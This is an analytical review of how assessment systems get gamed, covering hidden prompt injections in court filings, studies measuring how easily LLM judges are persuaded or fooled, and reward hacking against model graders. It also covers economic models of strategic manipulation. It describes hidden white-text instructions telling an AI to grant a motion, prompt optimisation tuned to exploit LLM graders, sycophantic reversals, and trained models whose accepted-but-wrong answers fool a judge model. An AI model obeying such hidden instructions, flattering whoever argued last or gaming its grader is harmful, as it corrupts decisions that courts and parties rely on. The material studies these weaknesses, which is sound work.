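In the first American case, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, had sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The court refused his request for a default, a ruling against a defendant who has failed to respond in time. On 24 July 2026 he tried again with a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". It contained an instruction, in tiny white type, for any AI model reading it to agree with the motion and work towards reversing the earlier refusal. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instruction. No AI tool was involved in the case.

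While reading the file on paper, Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space in these documents. He looked more closely and found the text. On 31 July he ordered Elliott to explain why the court shouldn't punish him, and warned him about concealed text.

Elliott kept hiding material in his filings, but it no longer included instructions. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes a hidden greeting that said he hoped the judge couldn't see it. He also hid a video link, which the court did not click. At the hearing on 4 August, Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen and that the later messages were jokes.

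404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes his fuller argument that only two outcomes were possible. Either the court had no AI system and nobody would ever discover the text, or it had one and the audit would confirm this. He left out the outcome that worried the judge, in which an AI system follows the instruction and nobody notices. As with the preprints, asking for a favourable result is a strange way to test whether a machine is reading.

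Spader ruled on 6 August. He could find no American decision on such conduct and turned to the one from Parauapebas. His reasoning does not depend on how language models work. He wrote that a filing is a communication to both the court and the opposing party, and both must be able to trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. Anything meant to sway a court, he added, has to be "said openly, on the record", so that the other side can hear it and reply. A secret message to the court's software breaks that rule much as a private word with the judge does. Spader also compared it to sending an automated agent to secretly communicate with a juror during a trial.

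Elliott's attempt could not have worked on the court, because the Connecticut courts don't use AI to review filings. Spader held that this was no excuse, "just as a concealed falsehood remains improper" when the person it was meant to deceive never reads it. Sending the secret message was itself wrong, so the court did not need to prove that anybody had received it. He also thought others would copy the tactic if he let it pass.

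This argument is convincing and practical. A rule that punished only successful attempts would be almost impossible to enforce, since the court would have to show what its software would have written without the hidden text. But the argument depends on the text being hidden, so it covers the Brazilian lawyer's hidden paragraphs of legal argument, which contained more persuasion than command, but not a visible sentence chosen purely for its effect on a machine.

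The penalty was mild. Elliott must now file documents on paper at the clerk's office instead of electronically, but his lawsuit continues. Alston & Bird, another law firm, links this leniency to his lack of a lawyer. Elliott objected that staff might scan a paper filing and that faint grey text could survive the scan. He has a point, although a clerk holding the page would be more likely to see grey text than white. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, wrote in September that the ruling appeared to be the first in the United States to punish an attack of this kind.

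### Whether hidden text has changed a decision

The hidden text almost certainly changed nothing in three of these cases. The Connecticut court used no AI, Galileu blocked the text in Parauapebas, and Zanin says he doesn't use such tools for his analysis. But somebody caught all of these attempts, and one that worked would be the hardest to catch. The São Paulo petition is more likely than the others to have worked, because it sat in the court's files for at least four months before anybody noticed the text. Even there, a tool would have had to read the petition and follow the hidden text, and a judge would then have had to accept the result.

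A 404 Media reporter gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporter asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but the motion repeated a request that had already failed once, so it might well have lost with or without the hidden text. A proper test would compare decisions from many runs of the same filing with the text and many without it. ChatGPT also mentioned the hidden text only when asked, and a judge who doesn't suspect anything won't ask. Techdirt refers to tests by lawyers in which some models quickly pointed out such text and others did not.

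Hidden text could also do harm indirectly. Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned in 2025 that it might bias a summary or affect how software sorts incoming cases. A judge who reads the biased summary and decides the case personally has used AI only as an assistant, and the ruling will contain no trace of the hidden instruction. Brazil requires a human to review AI output, but a reviewer who compares a draft with the visible petition won't see the hidden text that the software processed.

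Brazilian courts may at least be able to check afterwards whether hidden text affected a draft decision. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a November manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges. The manual explains national rules that let a judge use AI to help write a decision without telling the parties, but require the court's systems to log that use automatically. If a log shows that an AI tool helped with a case in which hidden text later turned up, the court could give the tool the petition again without the hidden text and see whether the draft changes. The losing party would have good reason to ask for this, but may never learn that the judge used AI.

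## Arguments and procedural moves tuned to an AI judge

A lawyer can also tailor arguments to an AI judge openly, in a brief that the other side can read and answer. The lawyer might make six short points instead of three long ones if the court's model tends to favor whichever side makes more points. How well this works depends on how much an AI judge's decision changes with the way a party argues.

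### Fifteen cases that divided the judges

The main attempt to measure this is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). A competent judge should answer an easy question correctly whatever the lawyers say, so Suttle and Lillis chose hard cases. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A language model summarised the facts of each case in three paragraphs.

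GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each model wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, five from the facts alone and five after also reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. That made 1,200 arguments.

Suttle and Lillis then repeatedly drew a random case and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and asked a third model to decide the case as a court in that country would. They used 20 judge configurations, some of them the same model with more or less room to reason before answering. All the judges received the same prompts, and together they made 24,000 decisions.

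Chance decided which side each advocate argued. If a judge took no notice of the advocacy, each advocate should therefore win about half the time. For two advocates who meet n times before the same judge and win m₁ and m₂ of those cases, Suttle and Lillis define pairwise persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is how far the better advocate's win rate is above one half. If two advocates meet 100 times and one wins 75, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won.

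Averaged across all pairings, the stronger advocate won about 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% to just over 90%. Every judge was persuadable to a statistically significant degree.

The low end of these ranges is less impressive than it looks, because chance alone produces a score above zero. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that ignored the advocates would still score about 0.04 on average, equivalent to a 54% win rate.

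| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most unequal pairing | Outcomes changed by reversing the order | Answers changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
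| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The table shows six of the 20 judges, the first three at their higher reasoning setting. The win rates are for advocates who had seen only the facts. For the last two columns, Suttle and Lillis replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google had withdrawn the older model.

These results apply to hard cases and very short arguments. Suttle and Lillis did not test the same arguments on senior lawyers or judges.

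Both researchers worry about parties who can't afford good representation. But the gap is between two chatbots from the same company, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. Someone who can't pay for a good lawyer may well be able to pay for the better chatbot, and if both sides use it, the advantage disappears.

### Swapping the parties

The order in which an AI judge reads the parties' arguments should not affect who wins. Suttle and Lillis tested this by reversing the order of the parties in the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Three judges consistently favoured whichever party came first, and five favoured whichever came second.

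Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases without any arguments, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree about 8% to 15% of the time, so the 11% of its decisions that changed after the swap may just reflect ordinary inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which implies that two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time. The 18% of its decisions that changed are therefore probably a real effect of order. Running the same arguments twice in the same order would give a better comparison.

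Litigants rarely choose who goes first, so they can't easily exploit an AI judge's sensitivity to the order of arguments. The judge's operator can guard against it by running every case in both orders and sending the case to a human if the results differ.

### When only one side argues

GPT-5 nano, a small model, had one of the lowest persuadability scores when it did little reasoning. But it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the parties swapped places, which is no more consistent than tossing a coin.

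Suttle and Lillis suspected that GPT-5 nano was hard to persuade only because it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. They asked each AI judge to decide the cases from the facts alone, then gave it the facts again with one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the side it had rejected and no opposing argument. GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A judge can get a low persuadability score because it has a firm view of the case or because it finds every argument convincing. A judge that finds every argument convincing gives way when it hears one side. When it hears both, the arguments cancel out and it chooses more or less at random, which produces the low score. Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet held fairly steady against one-sided arguments, so their low scores probably reflect a view of the case.

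Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports that the two researchers want persuadability to become a standard measure before courts adopt AI judges. A court that bought the system with the lowest persuadability score could end up with one of the worst judges, so it should also look at the one-sided test.

Real courts also often hear from only one side. In the Parauapebas case, for example, the employer never filed a response, so an AI judge would have read only the worker's version.

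In another variant, Suttle and Lillis left the judge's first decision in the conversation and then added the opposing argument. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often, 11% of the time instead of 17%. The rate rose from 11% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 29% to 88% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched off. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increases to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. A human judge who asks an assistant for its view and then pastes in one party's brief could unintentionally cause the same reversal.

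### Better law or better wording

The stronger advocates may have won by making better legal points, which is good advocacy, or only by wording the same points more attractively.

There is some evidence that the substance of an argument affects who wins. Suttle and Lillis had two copies of GPT-4o argue against each other, one that had read the real lawyers' arguments and one that had read only the facts. They did the same with GPT-5.1 and had four judges decide both contests. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates between 51% and 68%. Only one of these results was significant by itself, but the chance of all eight favoring that copy by luck is one in 256.

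Giving every advocate the real lawyers' points hardly closed the gap, though, which suggests that legal points weren't the main reason GPT-5.1 won. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the drops were small and none was significant. GPT-5.1 must have been doing something else better. It could have been phrasing, or applying the law to the facts more carefully, which is still good advocacy.

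Judges were also generally easier to persuade in American cases than in Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis read this as a further sign that substance matters, because models have more knowledge of American law and so can better recognise a good point about it. This evidence is weak, since there were only five cases from each country and the advocates presumably have more knowledge of American law too.

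Two law graduates each compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may therefore be responding to something the graduates didn't value, but the graduates agreed with each other too little to be a reliable standard.

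Suttle and Lillis also counted the separate points in each argument. Early essay scorers rewarded length, but AI judges did not consistently reward making more points. The side that made more points won 59% of the time with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, but only 43% to 45% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro. Of the eight judges with a significant preference, five favoured more points and three favoured fewer.

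Counting points was difficult. Two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of 50 arguments, and a language model did the full count. The Gemini judge's apparent preference for brevity could also be a preference for its own style, since Gemini made the fewest points as an advocate. Either way, a lawyer can't rely on one trick for every model and would need to know which one the court uses.

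In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), AI judges ranked 600 research ideas, and changing only the writing style replaced about 16% of the top 30. Appeals to emotion seem less reliable. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied both the precedent and how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant. The precedent strongly affected its decision, but the portrayal did not. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), emotional statements to simulated jurors sometimes helped the defendants and sometimes hurt them.

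In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) set a sensible standard for such tests. An AI judge's answer should change when a legally relevant fact changes and stay the same when only the framing changes. The legal models they tested often made both kinds of error. Their own system, LexGuard, reduced the effect of manipulative framing, but they don't claim it removed the effect entirely.

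### Practising on the grader

The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment wrote the best arguments they could, without tuning them or knowing which model would read them. A litigant who can practise on the judge, or on a similar model, might do better.

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model answer Swiss law exam questions and another grade the answers out of 100. After each round, the answering model analyzed the answers that had scored worse than before for possible reasons, then rewrote its own instructions. Six rounds raised its scores by 2.8 to 6.7 points on 2,541 new questions. This is a form of rehearsal that produces general instructions that work for many cases instead of one polished answer.

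The gains also carried over to a different grader. Instructions tuned to Qwen3-32B, a fairly lenient grader, raised the scores given by the stricter DeepSeek-V3 by 3.5 to 12.1 points. Instructions tuned to DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores given by Qwen3-32B by less, 1.0 to 5.8 points. A litigant might therefore benefit from practising on a public model even if the court keeps its own system secret, much as essays designed for e-rater also fooled competing systems.

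Whether this was gaming depends on whether the answers got better. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed ten questions with the largest gains and thought the answers had improved. The new answers identified the relevant law and worked through it in the order that German-tradition law schools teach, but they were also all longer. Ten answers chosen for their large gains are weak evidence about the rest. A proper test would have lawyers mark old and new answers without knowing which was which.

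In mathematics it is easier to check whether answers have improved. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school maths problems and rewarded them whenever a second model, which did not see the right answer, accepted their answer as correct. In one pairing of trained model and judge, the share of test answers accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. The reasoning in one accepted answer was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

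A larger judge from the same family was harder to fool. Its acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, while the share of right answers stayed at 33%. Courts would use far more capable models than these, and retraining a model changes its answers more than redrafting changes a lawyer's brief. But hard legal questions have no answer key, so if lawyers got better at convincing an AI judge without having better cases, the court could not detect this by checking decisions against one.

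### Newer judges

Suttle and Lillis tested models from 2025, whose developers have since released much stronger ones. Among their large commercial judges, more reasoning generally went with lower persuadability, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But the differences were small, and the pattern often reversed among smaller models.

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) used somewhat newer models, with Kimi-K2.5 as the judge in its standard set-up. Replacing the plaintiff's model with a stronger one raised the score for the quality of the judgment to 5.82, while a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. The choice of advocates therefore still affected the quality of the judgment, but these scores don't show whether the stronger party won more often. Nobody seems to have repeated the persuadability test on the models released in the second half of 2026.

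### Altered laws

Besides arguments, parties give a judge legal sources. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when those sources are wrong. It used 1,127 multiple-choice questions, written by a language model from official documents, about how one piece of European Union law affects another, such as whether a later regulation repeals an earlier one.

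Seven models answered the questions once without any documents, once with the true documents, and once with altered versions. The altered versions changed things like dates, exceptions or the relationship between two laws, but didn't state the wrong answer outright. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

| Model | No documents | True documents | Altered documents | Altered documents, medical questions |
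|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 88% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 19% |

The figures are the shares of correct answers. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the altered documents made most of the models less accurate than guessing.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer too readily to legal authority, that larger models do so more, and that the problem is worse in law than in medicine. The figures support the first claim better than the other two. Only the two GPT-OSS models did clearly better on altered medical documents than on altered legal ones, and four of the seven did worse. Size had no consistent effect either, since Qwen3 8B resisted the altered laws slightly better than Qwen3 4B. Models that read documents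 well may simply be easier to mislead with false ones.

It is also debatable whether this deference is a fault. Whether one regulation repeals another depends on their text, and a human given a convincing forgery and no way to check it would get the answer wrong too. Real courts can check the text, and an AI judge that looked up the law in an official database, instead of relying on the version in a party's brief, would avoid most of the problem. A lawyer who altered a statute would also be committing serious misconduct, and an opponent would probably notice. The danger is greatest where the tool works only from the filings and nobody opposes the claim.

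### Winning by procedure

Litigants can also gain from moves that have little to do with the merits, such as demanding so many documents that the other side settles to save money. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) uses a simulation to test whether AI litigants would find such tactics. A plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing from 13 moves, including requesting documents, asking for sanctions and offering to settle. Written rules determine what each move costs and when it is blocked.

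The simulated judge is a set of probabilities rather than a language model, and it reads no arguments. The permissive version grants 65% of motions and rarely imposes sanctions, while the strict version grants 35% and imposes them more often.

Badhe compared four kinds of litigant. The first followed simple hand-written rules, and the second asked GPT-4o for each move. The third learned which general tactic to use and left the details to GPT-4o. The fourth learned its moves by trial and error over 300 practice cases. Each litigant's "exploit score" combined how much it raised the other side's costs and burdened their schedule with how hard it pushed for settlement when its case was weak, adjusted for keeping within the rules.

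| Litigant | Win rate (settlements count as half) | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 74% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Learned tactics with GPT-4o | 57% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43% | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 25% | 40.0 | 8.3 |

In one sequence, a litigant kept making moderate document requests, with settlement offers in between. Each request raised the opponent's costs, but none was large enough to bring sanctions. Every step was allowed, and lawyers will recognise the tactic.

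LegalSim is weaker evidence that AI litigants discover such exploits by themselves. The litigant trained by trial and error earned points for burdening its opponent, and its own costs counted for much less, so Badhe had partly built the tactic into the goal. The hand-written rules, which involved no learning, had the highest exploit scores but won least often, so harassing the other side was not the way to win in this simulation.

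Two of the paper's other conclusions don't fit its figures. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation, but the average exploit score was 24.6 at the lowest sanction setting and 25.7 at the highest. The trial-and-error litigant had the best win rate, but it tied for last with the litigant that used hand-written rules in a rating based on all the match-ups.

The simulated judge's probabilities also stay the same however often a party repeats a move, which favours this kind of tactic, whereas a human judge may lose patience at the fifth request for documents. An AI judge that rules on each request separately, without seeing the history of the case, could have the same weakness.

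## Why these systems could be gamed

Nearly every assessment relies on proxies that people can change without changing what it is meant to measure, so proxies alone can't explain why some systems were gamed much more than others. The cases also differ in how people learned the rule, whether they could practise, how much effort or money gaming took, and what they risked.

| System | Proxies that can move without the construct | Knowledge of the rule | Feedback and rehearsal | Cost of changing the proxy | Checks against outside records | Paid intermediaries | Penalties |
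|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater | Length, rare words, structure | Features published | Practice website | Some memorising | None, but a human reader on the GRE | Coaching schools | Low mark from the human reader |
| FICO score | Utilisation, age of accounts | Main factors published, formula secret | Borrowers can see their score | Nothing to $2,000 | Lenders' reports | Piggybacking and credit repair companies | None known |
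| Google | Words, links, a site's reputation | Policies published, weights secret | Unlimited, on the real system | From a little typing to buying links | Few | SEO consultants | Demotion |
| COMPAS | Answers about drugs, friends, attitudes | Formula secret | Little | One false answer | Criminal record | Lawyers, mainly on legal rights | None known |
| VI-SPDAT | Nearly every answer | Scoring sheet available | Word of mouth in shelters | One false answer | Some eligibility checks later | None known | Possible refusal later |
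| SISBEN | Recorded answers about home and family | Officials had the formula | Officials had the scoring program | Almost nothing for officials | Home visits, identity papers | None known, but politicians helped | None known |
| Tests for injury claims | Reported symptoms, effort | Items secret, research public | Little | Small, but holding back weakens the claim | Few for how someone feels | Lawyers | Lost claim |
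| Résumé screening | Hidden keywords | Guessed from job adverts | Little | Almost nothing | Few before an interview | None known | Probably rejection, if noticed |

Most of these systems are well known because people gamed them, so a feature they share is not necessarily the cause of the gaming. Comparisons within a single case are better evidence. In Colombia, the suspicious jump at the poverty threshold appeared only where officials had both a motive and the formula. On the MMPI-2, people faking an illness benefited from learning how the detector works but not from learning about the illness, so it also matters which part of the rule people know.

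The evidence that rehearsal and paid help make systems easier to game is weaker. Google faces more of both than any other system here, and its contest with people trying to game it has lasted longest, but ranking first on Google is also worth a lot of money, which could explain the long contest instead.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus that cost. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant changes features to gain acceptance only if the cost is less than 2. Jury aims to give as many people as possible the decision they deserved before they changed anything.

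Suppose someone needs 10 more points to get a benefit worth $30. Genuine improvement costs $5 a point, or $50 in total, for a loss of $20. Gaming the assessment costs $2 a point, or $20 in total, for a profit of $10, so the person games it.

Now suppose the assessor catches 30% of those who game and imposes a penalty of 50 on them. The expected cost of gaming rises by 0.3 × 50 = 15, from 20 to 35. This exceeds the benefit, so gaming is no longer worthwhile.

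Refusing the benefit to people who get caught deters gaming much less than a penalty does. If refusal is the only risk, gaming brings in 0.7 × 30 = 21 on average and costs 20, so it is still slightly worthwhile. The penalty also has to grow as detection becomes rarer. In this example, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty must exceed 10. An assessor who catches one cheat in a hundred would need a penalty of more than 1,000, and few people would think that fair if the assessor sometimes made mistakes.

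Deterring someone from gaming doesn't make them improve, because improvement still costs 50. They give up the benefit instead, unless the assessor can bring the cost of improvement below 3 per point.

Hardt and colleagues look for a solution without penalties. Because Jury moves first, it can choose a rule that allows for Contestant's response, in the simplest case by raising the pass mark. Suppose everyone with more than 50 points deserves the benefit. At 2 a point, nobody will pay for 15 points or more, so Jury sets the pass mark at 65. Someone with 51 points deserves the benefit and passes by buying 14 more for 28. Someone with 49 doesn't deserve it and fails, because the 16 points they need would cost 32, which is more than they will pay.

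However, the solution shuts out honest people who deserve the benefit, because someone with 60 points now has to game the system to get it. The solution also works only if gaming costs everyone the same. Someone who can game at a cost of 1 per point, perhaps because a relative does it for free, will add up to 29 points, and so can pass with as few as 36 to begin with.

Finding the best rule is also hard for a computer when costs are more complicated. Hardt and colleagues proved that even finding a rule close to the best one can be intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, to finding a rule that is merely better than its near neighbours.

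The model's bigger weakness is that it assumes people choose their answers by weighing gains against losses. A false answer on the VI-SPDAT takes no effort and a home is worth a great deal, so under the model nearly everyone should lie to get one. But workers in Minnesota more often described clients hiding their problems, which lowered the clients' scores. The model can account for shame and conscience, but an assessor can't easily measure them.

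### When a score can reward improvement

An assessor can sometimes choose proxies and weights that make improvement a better option than gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this is possible, using the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework.

An hour of cheating raises a student's test score by 3 points, and an hour of copying answers from the internet raises the homework score by 3. An hour of studying raises both scores by 2. Cheating is therefore the fastest way to do well on the test, and copying is the fastest way to do well on the homework. But studying is the fastest way to raise both, because matching one hour of it would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes altogether.

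Whether students study then depends on how much each part counts toward the grade. In six hours, a student can get 12 points on each part by studying, or 18 on the test and nothing on the homework by cheating. If the two parts count equally, studying gives a grade of 12 and cheating gives 9. If the test counts for 80%, studying still gives 12 but cheating gives 14.4. In this simple version, studying is the best choice when the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

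If an hour of studying raised each score by only 1 point, students could get the same gains from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying, so no choice of weights would get them to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that more elaborate grading wouldn't help either, as long as higher scores never lead to a lower grade. If any such scheme can get students to put in the right kind of effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

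The method works because studying improves both proxies, while each kind of cheating improves only one. But in the credit case, one rented card improved several factors at once, so no choice of weights among those factors would have made renting pointless. BABEL likewise produced essays that were long, used rare words and had a tidy structure.

Some scores, such as measures of need, have no improvement to reward, because nobody wants homeless people to become more vulnerable. A measure of need may even discourage people from getting help. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who argues that a child welfare tool that counts a family's use of public services could lead parents to avoid food stamps.

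The teacher in the example also knows exactly how much each kind of effort achieves, and the students understand the grading. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who misunderstand the rule. The assumption about the teacher's knowledge is harder to drop, because an assessor who doesn't know how much effort gaming takes can't choose the right weights.

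### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) used a field experiment to measure how hard it is to game a score. As far as they know, no score designed to anticipate gaming had been tested before on people who were actually trying to game it.

Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they called or texted and which apps they opened. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a small loan. The researchers weren't allowed to lend money, so they paid participants according to the app's predictions about them.

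In some weeks, participants were paid the same whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved. In others, the app offered money for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change that behaviour. Sending more texts was easy, but getting other people to call was harder. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

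The researchers then built two kinds of score. The standard one used whichever behaviours best predicted a quality such as income in the normal weeks. The robust one used the measured costs to predict how people would respond, and chose the weights that would work best afterwards. In its simplest form, the prediction for each behaviour is

new behaviour = normal behaviour + weight ÷ cost

For example, the standard income score subtracted 0.395 cents for every text sent, because people with higher incomes sent fewer. The estimated cost for texts was 0.035, so a typical person should send about 0.395 ÷ 0.035 = 11 fewer texts that week. The score added more for each outgoing call, 0.625 cents, but the estimated cost for calls was 0.48, so the same person should make only about one extra call. The robust score therefore cut the weight on texts by almost three-quarters and the weight on calls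 by only 13%.

In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. The score each participant faced, and whether they saw its weights, were chosen at random. Those who saw the weights also got a calculator to try out different behaviour. The table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) for all the qualities together.

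| | Weights kept secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust score | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard score raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust score instead led to an error only 9.3% higher than that of the standard score when kept secret. The difference between the two disclosed scores was statistically significant for all the qualities together, but not for income alone.

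This is good evidence that an assessor can reduce the damage from gaming by measuring how difficult gaming is. It is weaker evidence for lending money this way, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income in the normal weeks, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate. The experiment also used simple scores with at most three behaviours each, partly so that people could read them on a small screen.

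Measuring the costs takes a large experiment. Asking people to predict them is cheaper but less reliable. When the researchers asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond, the correlation between predicted and measured costs was only 0.30. Using those predictions still improved the income score in simulations, but it didn't help with a score for intelligence.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated two common defences. Dropping every behaviour that people can easily change made the scores harder to game, but it also discarded useful information. Retraining the score each time people adapted came close to the robust score after about four rounds and then got worse. In another simulation, designed to show how badly retraining can go, the score never settled, alternating between putting a lot of weight on an easily faked behaviour and putting hardly any on it.

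### The argument over secrecy

In Kenya, both secret scores did better than both disclosed ones, which is a point in favour of secrecy. People who didn't know the weights mostly guessed wrong. About 61% of the measured changes in their behaviour were in the direction that lowered their pay, whereas 75% were in the direction that raised it when the weights were disclosed.

But the participants had little chance to learn. Björkegren and colleagues mention a swindler who had more time. According to a 2015 Bloomberg report, he spent several months studying a lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out the lender's secret formula, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

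The usual argument for secrecy is clearest for taxes. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a formula to choose which returns to audit, and keeps both the formula and each taxpayer's score secret. If people knew what triggers an audit, those whose returns wouldn't trigger one could cheat with less risk. Police forces, lenders and insurers make similar arguments.

Cofone and Strandburg think these organisations use the argument far too broadly. They name Bambauer and Zarsky among the scholars who raise the concern about gaming. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), a draft of their article, they call Bambauer and Zarsky's work one of the few serious analyses of the problem, but criticise it for not examining closely enough when disclosure leads to gaming.

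Bambauer and Zarsky focus on the whole series of moves and countermoves. They describe four ways to game an algorithm: avoiding detection, changing one's conduct, obscuring information and reporting false information. They argue that rules encouraging or discouraging these moves have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy, so reducing gaming or increasing disclosure is not always better.

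Cofone and Strandburg ask what a person could do with the information disclosed. Their example is a tool that helps decide whether to release prisoners early. The authorities want to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but the tool predicts whether the police will arrest the prisoner again for anything. Prisoners can't change the choice of what to predict, so disclosing it can't lead to gaming, and it lets the public argue about whether the tool predicts the right thing. Prisoners can't normally alter the database either, so they can be shown their own records and correct mistakes. They can change their behaviour, but to do that effectively they need to know which behaviour counts and roughly how much, and they may have to change many things at once.

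Gaming does harm only if it leads to worse decisions. A prisoner who behaves well to get a better score may be doing what the authorities want.

Cofone and Strandburg consider false input unlikely in many automated systems because the people being assessed have no part in collecting the data. This argument is convincing for records that somebody else keeps, such as arrests, but less convincing for most of the cases here, in which the people being assessed wrote the essay, answered the questionnaire or reported the symptoms themselves. The VI-SPDAT always relied on people's own answers, and in Colombia the officials who collected the data were the main problem.

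Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complexity protects an algorithm, because few people can understand a formula with hundreds of features. But people don't need to understand a formula if they can keep trying until something works, as Google's manipulators and the man with the SIM cards did. Anyone who finds a method can also sell it. Cofone and Strandburg quote two other law professors, Citron and Pasquale, who argue that the signals in a credit file cost far more to fabricate than a link farm. That is probably true for someone working alone, but piggybacking companies sold credit histories ready-made.

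Secrecy seems to work best when people get only one attempt and learn little from the result, as with the exact items on a psychological test, but it works badly when people can try repeatedly and see the results. In either case, the assessor can usually disclose what the score is meant to predict and where the data come from, and let people check their own records. Cofone and Strandburg make the stronger argument on this point.

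Secrecy also disadvantages honest people. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that it favours insiders who know how the system works, such as SEO consultants.

### What the other defences achieved

Patching means blocking a trick after somebody has found it. ETS's BABEL detector and Google's updates both limited the damage from gaming but didn't remove the weakness that allowed it. A search engine without patches would presumably be much worse.

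Some fixes harmed honest people more than others. ETS's detector rarely flagged a decent essay. Lowering the cut-off on the SIMS flagged more genuine patients, and excluding authorised users from the FICO score would have hurt people with short credit files who had honestly joined a relative's card.

Checking answers against outside evidence was more reliable, as long as the evidence was independent. A defendant can't hide a conviction that is already on file, and a human reader still scored any GRE essay that e-rater had overrated. A check is much less reliable when the person doing it has a reason to cheat, as in Colombia.

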